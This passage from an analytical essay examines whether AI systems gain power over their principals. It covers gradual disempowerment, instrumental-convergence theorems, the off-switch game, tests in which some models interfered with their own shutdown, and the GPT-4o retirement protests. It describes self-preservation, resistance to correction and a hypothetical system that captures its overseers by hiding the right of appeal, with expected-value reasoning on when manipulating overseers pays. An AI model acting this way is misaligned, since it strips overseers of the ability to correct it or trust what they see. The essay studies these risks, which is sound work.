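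Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they may struggle to afford food and energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and electricity. Employers and ministries could bring about either result through choices that each look reasonable, without any AI system wanting anything.

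One objection is that people would notice and stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the institutions people would use to stop it are under the same pressure. A government might try to protect jobs, for example, while depending on taxes from the companies eliminating them. This is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not impossible. Governments have regulated powerful industries that paid a lot of tax, and citizens would start to object while they still had votes and savings.

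Another objection is that people can have political influence without working much. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them. A defender of the argument can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, in states that still need those workers. Nobody has seen how a democracy treats its citizens when it needs almost none of them to work, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the example of pensioners.

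People also own the AI systems. If the systems do what their owners want, automation moves influence from workers to owners, which may be unjust but does not disempower humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power could become concentrated in this way, but they think AI systems could also gain a great deal of it, because their work would be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee. Besides the loss of wages, the argument has to show that owners cannot detect when the systems diverge from their wishes, or would lose too much by acting on it.

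*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that growing dependence could gradually erode human agency, but holds that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People may keep effective decision rights, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Each step from delegation to permanent loss therefore needs its own evidence. This qualifies the argument but does not refute it, because people could lose those alternatives as withdrawal becomes harder, even while they keep the formal right to decide.

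### A trapped principal

An irrevocable delegation leaves the principal with less power, but it doesn't necessarily give the agent any. A town that has grown up below a dam may be unable to remove it without flooding thousands of homes, but nobody would say that the dam holds power over the town. Similarly, a government that has fixed its currency to gold may have to keep interest rates high in a recession, because abandoning the gold standard could cause investors to take their money abroad. The investors may have power over the government, but the standard doesn't, because it is only a rule.

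The benefits system differs from both because it has discretion, but it had the same discretion when the office could still withdraw it easily. As withdrawal becomes harder, the system could diverge further from what the office wants before the office removed it, though not every system can use that extra latitude.

Suppose a system that follows a learned proxy refuses 3 percentage points too many claims. If the cost of withdrawal rises from £10 million to £40 million, it still refuses 3 points too many, because nothing in its behaviour depends on the office's limit. A system with the emergent goal of paying out as little as possible, and with a good estimate of the limit, could go from just under 5 points to just under 10. The higher cost gives this second system more ways to pursue its goal, as it would a self-interested clerk. (If the system also worked to make itself harder to remove,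 that would be resistance.)

The vendor can benefit from the office's position whichever system it has sold. If withdrawal costs £40 million and the present divergence costs £10 million, the vendor could demand up to £30 million more before the office would do better to leave. An irreplaceable employee has the same kind of leverage because he can threaten to resign, but a system that favours no outcome has no use for such a threat. Some of the power the office loses may therefore pass to the vendor, even though the vendor decides no claims.

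A principal can also be trapped while its agent holds power, as with a government and its central bank. The government has limited its own options, and the bank's officials set interest rates according to their judgement, so the rates would be different if they judged differently. The benefits system resembles the bank to the extent that it has something that counts as a judgement or a preference. Otherwise the office is more like the town below the dam, although the vendor may still have power over the claimants.

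Being trapped is a matter of degree, since even at £40 million the office would withdraw a system that refused 11 percentage points too many claims. It also results from earlier decisions. The managers who dismissed the caseworkers could have kept them, and by using their power over the claims this way they left their successors with less of it. A manager who arrives five years later may truthfully say that she cannot afford to remove the system, which her predecessors could not have said when they dismissed the staff.

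## The ability to resist correction

A principal that can bear the consequences of withdrawing a delegation may still meet resistance when it tries. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society* (Weber, 1922), the sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Someone can hold this power without using it, so it can exist even when no one resists.

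Weber doesn't specify whose resistance matters. A bailiff can choose which of a debtor's goods to seize and take them over the debtor's protests, but he stops if the court recalls him. He prevails against the debtor but not against the court, which is his principal. A general who ignores an order to give up his command prevails against his principal as well. Weber also remarked that rulers often appear formally as servants or agents of the people they rule, and that this doesn't make their rule less authoritarian. Calling someone an agent therefore doesn't establish whether he or his principal would win a dispute.

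The benefits system is in the bailiff's position, at least toward claimants, because a claimant who rejects its decision still gets no money. Much AI safety research is about a separate question, whether such a system could also prevail against the office.

Some definitions of power leave out resistance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the ability to influence outcomes. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept anyone else's choice of toppings. Each has absolute power over the order in his sense, but they can't all have it in Weber's sense, because if two of them insisted on different toppings, at least one would lose.

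### Why a task can be a reason not to stop

An agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own survival. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later condensed it to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call survival an instrumentally convergent goal because it helps an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.

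Suppose the benefits system's objective is to decide all 10,000 claims by the end of the month, and staff want to stop it after 6,000. Stopping would leave 4,000 claims undecided, so the objective gives the system a reason to keep running. Running is only a means to that objective, so this isn't self-interest. If the office installed a replacement that would decide the other 4,000 just as well, the system would have no reason to object, whereas a clerk who needed his salary would.

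An emergent goal makes the offer less reassuring. A system that aims to keep appeals low has a reason to oppose a replacement that doesn't share this aim, however good the replacement is at deciding claims. The system would still be protecting the aim rather than itself.

### What the theorems prove

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form. They considered an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and asked how its best course of action changes when the same rewards are shuffled among the states. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two places there. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so a patient agent avoids it in the other four. If the room had nine places, the agent would avoid shutdown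 in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result, and conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

Tarsney's proofs need fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. His agent maximises expected utility, and its goals are random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values. If one option lets the agent do everything another option would, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually meets this condition, because a destroyed agent has only one possible future, and a surviving agent could normally bring about that same future by doing nothing.

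Tarsney also proved that this reasoning often gives no answer. In one simple case, there are three possible outcomes and two positions the agent could take. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless should take the first position, for an expected value of 1 rather than 0.8. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and two worthless should take the second, for 0.6 rather than 0.5. Which position is more powerful, in a sense that predicts what the agent will do, therefore depends on what the agent wants.

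The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. It is much weaker for an agent among many strong parties, as a benefits system is, because seeking power there is risky and closes off other options.

Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

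His most inventive objection to Turner and colleagues replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had eight places and the room had two, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in eight shuffles out of ten. The theorem would then suggest that most agents will choose to stay in Dreamland for ever, and the danger would be easy to remove. One could reply that a clever agent would see that Dreamland is no better than being switched off, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents will do.

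Thorstad also objects that shuffled rewards reveal little about an actual agent, whose values come from training. A person who helps an old lady across the street might rob her if his values were shuffled, but that doesn't make his helping her a matter of luck. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), he makes a similar point about a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training, however differently those rewards would make it act in new situations. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one.

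These are strong objections to predicting a catastrophe from the theorems alone. They are weaker against the modest claim that a task can supply a reason to avoid being stopped, which Thorstad doesn't deny. He refrains from robbing banks because he has many other values, and a system with one narrow aim may not have them.

### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid any assumption about how goals are distributed. Let *X* be how much of its goal an agent expects to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, *v* the probability that people do intervene, and *L* the average loss to the goal when they do. The agent can then expect to achieve:

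*X* − *vL*

With *X* = 100, *v* = 10% and *L* = 80, the possibility of human override lowers the agent's expected value by 8, whether its goal is to make paper clips or to process claims. Other things being equal, the agent therefore benefits from anything that makes people less likely to intervene.

Clark argues that an agent has an incentive to resist correction under certain conditions. The agent must need to keep running for some time to achieve its goal. It must also treat that goal as settled and see no value in humans correcting either the goal or its mistakes in pursuing it. Even then, Clark claims only that the incentive exists, not that the agent will act on it, because the agent could respond in several ways. It could accept the setback to its goal, make itself indispensable, influence the people who might intervene, or try to remove their control.

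Whether influence is worthwhile depends on the risk of discovery. Suppose an attempt uses 1 unit and has a 50% chance of recovering 6 of the 8 units the agent expects to lose from being overridden. The expected gain is 2 if nothing goes wrong. If the attempt provokes people to step in, the agent loses 90 instead of 8, so the attempt is worth making only if the chance of provoking them is below 2/82, or about 2.4%. An agent that people seldom have reason to stop gains little by resisting them. If the chance of intervention were only 1% to begin with, the agent's expected loss from being overridden would be 0.8, which is less than the 1 unit an attempt uses.

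Benevolent goals don't remove the incentive to resist correction. A system that aims at human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may have a reason to manage the few people who oversee it, since doing so need not make anyone else worse off. Clark concedes that this depends on what welfare is. If being governed by something unaccountable is itself bad for people, a system that cares about their welfare has to count that as a harm.

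He also separates trust, where overseers intervene less because they accurately see that the system works well, from capture, where they intervene less because the system has distorted what they see. Suppose the office uses the number of appeals to decide when to retrain its home-help system. By hiding the right of appeal in its letters, the system would also make its own correction less likely, without disobeying any instruction. Appeals would fall too if the system were working well, so the office couldn't tell capture from trust by counting them.

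### The off-switch game

Clark's argument doesn't apply to an agent that expects to learn something from being stopped. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed such an agent in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot aims only to do what is best for a human, but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

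Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a human who always decides correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the human is best for the robot because the human allows the action only when it is good. The benefit comes from the human's knowledge, so the robot would gain nothing from a switch that operated at random.

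If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, some good actions don't happen and some bad ones do. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.4 × 10 × *p* = 6 − 10*p*

This is more than 2 only while *p* is below 0.4. If the human errs more often than that, the robot has a reason to bypass the switch for the human's own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, where the car shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

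The limit of 0.4 is the same as the robot's own probability of being wrong about the action. This holds in general for these payoffs, as long as the robot thinks the action is more likely to be good than bad:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a reliable human | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
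| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the human, so it treats any attempt to switch it off as a mistake. It is indifferent between leaving the switch alone and bypassing it if the human never errs, and otherwise prefers to bypass the switch. It reasons this way whether or not its certainty is justified. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

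Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but eventually makes the robot less useful, because it can no longer tell which actions to propose. They also assumed that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

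The game shows that resistance requires neither self-interest nor conflicting goals, since the robot and the human want the same thing throughout. But its remedy works only for a system that aims to benefit the human. If a system's emergent goal is to keep appeals low, an official's decision to switch it off gives it no evidence about how to reduce appeals, so it could be very uncertain and still have no reason to defer.

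Thorstad relies on a similar idea in his reply to Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks, either because it respects the request or takes it as a warning. Defenders of Thornley's view can reply that this assumes the agent already cares what people want.

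### Tests on current models

Tests since 2025 have found that some leading models interfere with their own shutdown to finish a task, and that how often they do so varies greatly with the model and the instructions.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who carried out the most comprehensive study, concluded that resistance to shutdown may be hard to eliminate in some systems. Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence of a serious danger. The study covered a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and after the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, one of the thirteen accounted for most of the remaining resistance. He adds that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions even clearer.

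On this reading, the models misjudged which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. That would be an error about permission, like the one Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have made in the cybersecurity incidents. But before the instructions were clarified, the three most capable models interfered in the great majority of trials. People are likely to need an off switch most in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the instructions, so it is a weakness if the switch works reliably only when those instructions are carefully worded.

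The DeepMind team also found that the behaviour disappeared when it told the models they had to stop because a more capable system would replace them. This result fits the instrumental explanation better than self-interest, since a model that valued its own survival should have resisted more, while one that cared only about the task would have less reason to object. The result also fits a model that follows instructions more readily when someone gives a reason.

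### The protests over GPT-4o

People can resist a system's withdrawal even if the system does nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days chief executive Sam Altman said that paying customers could keep it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to another model. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

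The protests delayed the withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it, and they continued afterwards. In October a campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, as the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Publishing them would have changed much more than the earlier reprieve, because OpenAI couldn't take back a model that thousands of people had copied. In November, users objected to the retirement of another model, GPT-5.6, as Blake (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*.

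The protesters had several motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found that 27% expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion. Other posts came from people who had built their work around it or who resented losing the choice. In a much larger collection of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed about 11% as collective action and 10% as concerned with users' rights and AI governance. These findings make it hard to accept the suggestion in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that the movement was a grief reaction and not a rational assessment of what users had lost. Some protesters were probably reacting out of grief and others out of a rational assessment.

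*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. GPT-4o would have had elicitory power, like the godfather whose henchmen act unasked, only if its users' behaviour depended on what the model favoured. There is no evidence that it favoured staying in service, and if it had favoured retirement, its users would presumably have protested anyway. They were pursuing their own wishes, as residents do when they campaign to save a local railway station. Whatever power delayed the withdrawal was theirs, and OpenAI's later decision shows how limited it was.

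This kind of resistance could still shape which models survive. If companies keep the models with the most devoted defenders, endearing models will last longer than equally useful ones that nobody would miss, though none of them aims to last. But if a model became more endearing when it learned that its developer planned to retire it, its users' resistance would be partly its own doing.

### Resistance as a test of power

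An agent can hold power over others without being able to defeat its principal. A judge who would step down as soon as parliament lawfully removed her still has power over the defendants she sentences. More plausibly, a power-holder must be able to prevail against the people under its power. The system would have no power over claimants who could ignore its refusals and collect their money anyway. It would prevail only because the office's payment software enforces its decisions, but on Weber's definition the basis of that ability doesn't matter.

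A defender of the instrument argument could object that the judge decides her own cases, whereas the office could take any claim back from the system, so the system's success against claimants is really the office's. This is a good objection when the office knows what the system is doing. But when 9,800 decisions a month go unread, the office can lack effective control through ignorance, even if the system would obey every order it received.

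Resistance isn't sufficient for power either. A rusted bolt resists removal, but it has no power. A program that restarts whenever its owner closes it, but only changes the colour of the screen, thwarts its owner without gaining any meaningful power. A failed attempt to resist is even weaker evidence of power, since a model that tries and fails to prevent its shutdown may have revealed an aim, but not an ability to achieve it.

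Resistance to correction can be evidence that a system has a goal of its own, but its strength depends on the other possible explanations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have an emergent goal that they would protect. In a test with unclear instructions, 60 of these interfere with shutdown, as do 180 of the other 900 because they misunderstand what the office wants. Only a quarter of the systems that interfere have such a goal. If clear instructions reduced the numbers to 50 and 9, the share would be 85%, so the dispute over the wording of the shutdown tests matters a great deal. Interference that took a new form each time someone blocked it would be even stronger evidence.

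Obedience is harder to interpret. In the clearer test, 50 of the 941 systems that allow shutdown also have a goal they would protect in other circumstances. Some might comply because they recognise a test, and others might have no need to resist because their overseers already see only what suits the goal. An office that has never tried to stop its system has even less evidence. It could switch the system off for a day without warning, or tell it that a replacement with different objectives will take over. People who don't rely on the system's reports could then check what it does next.
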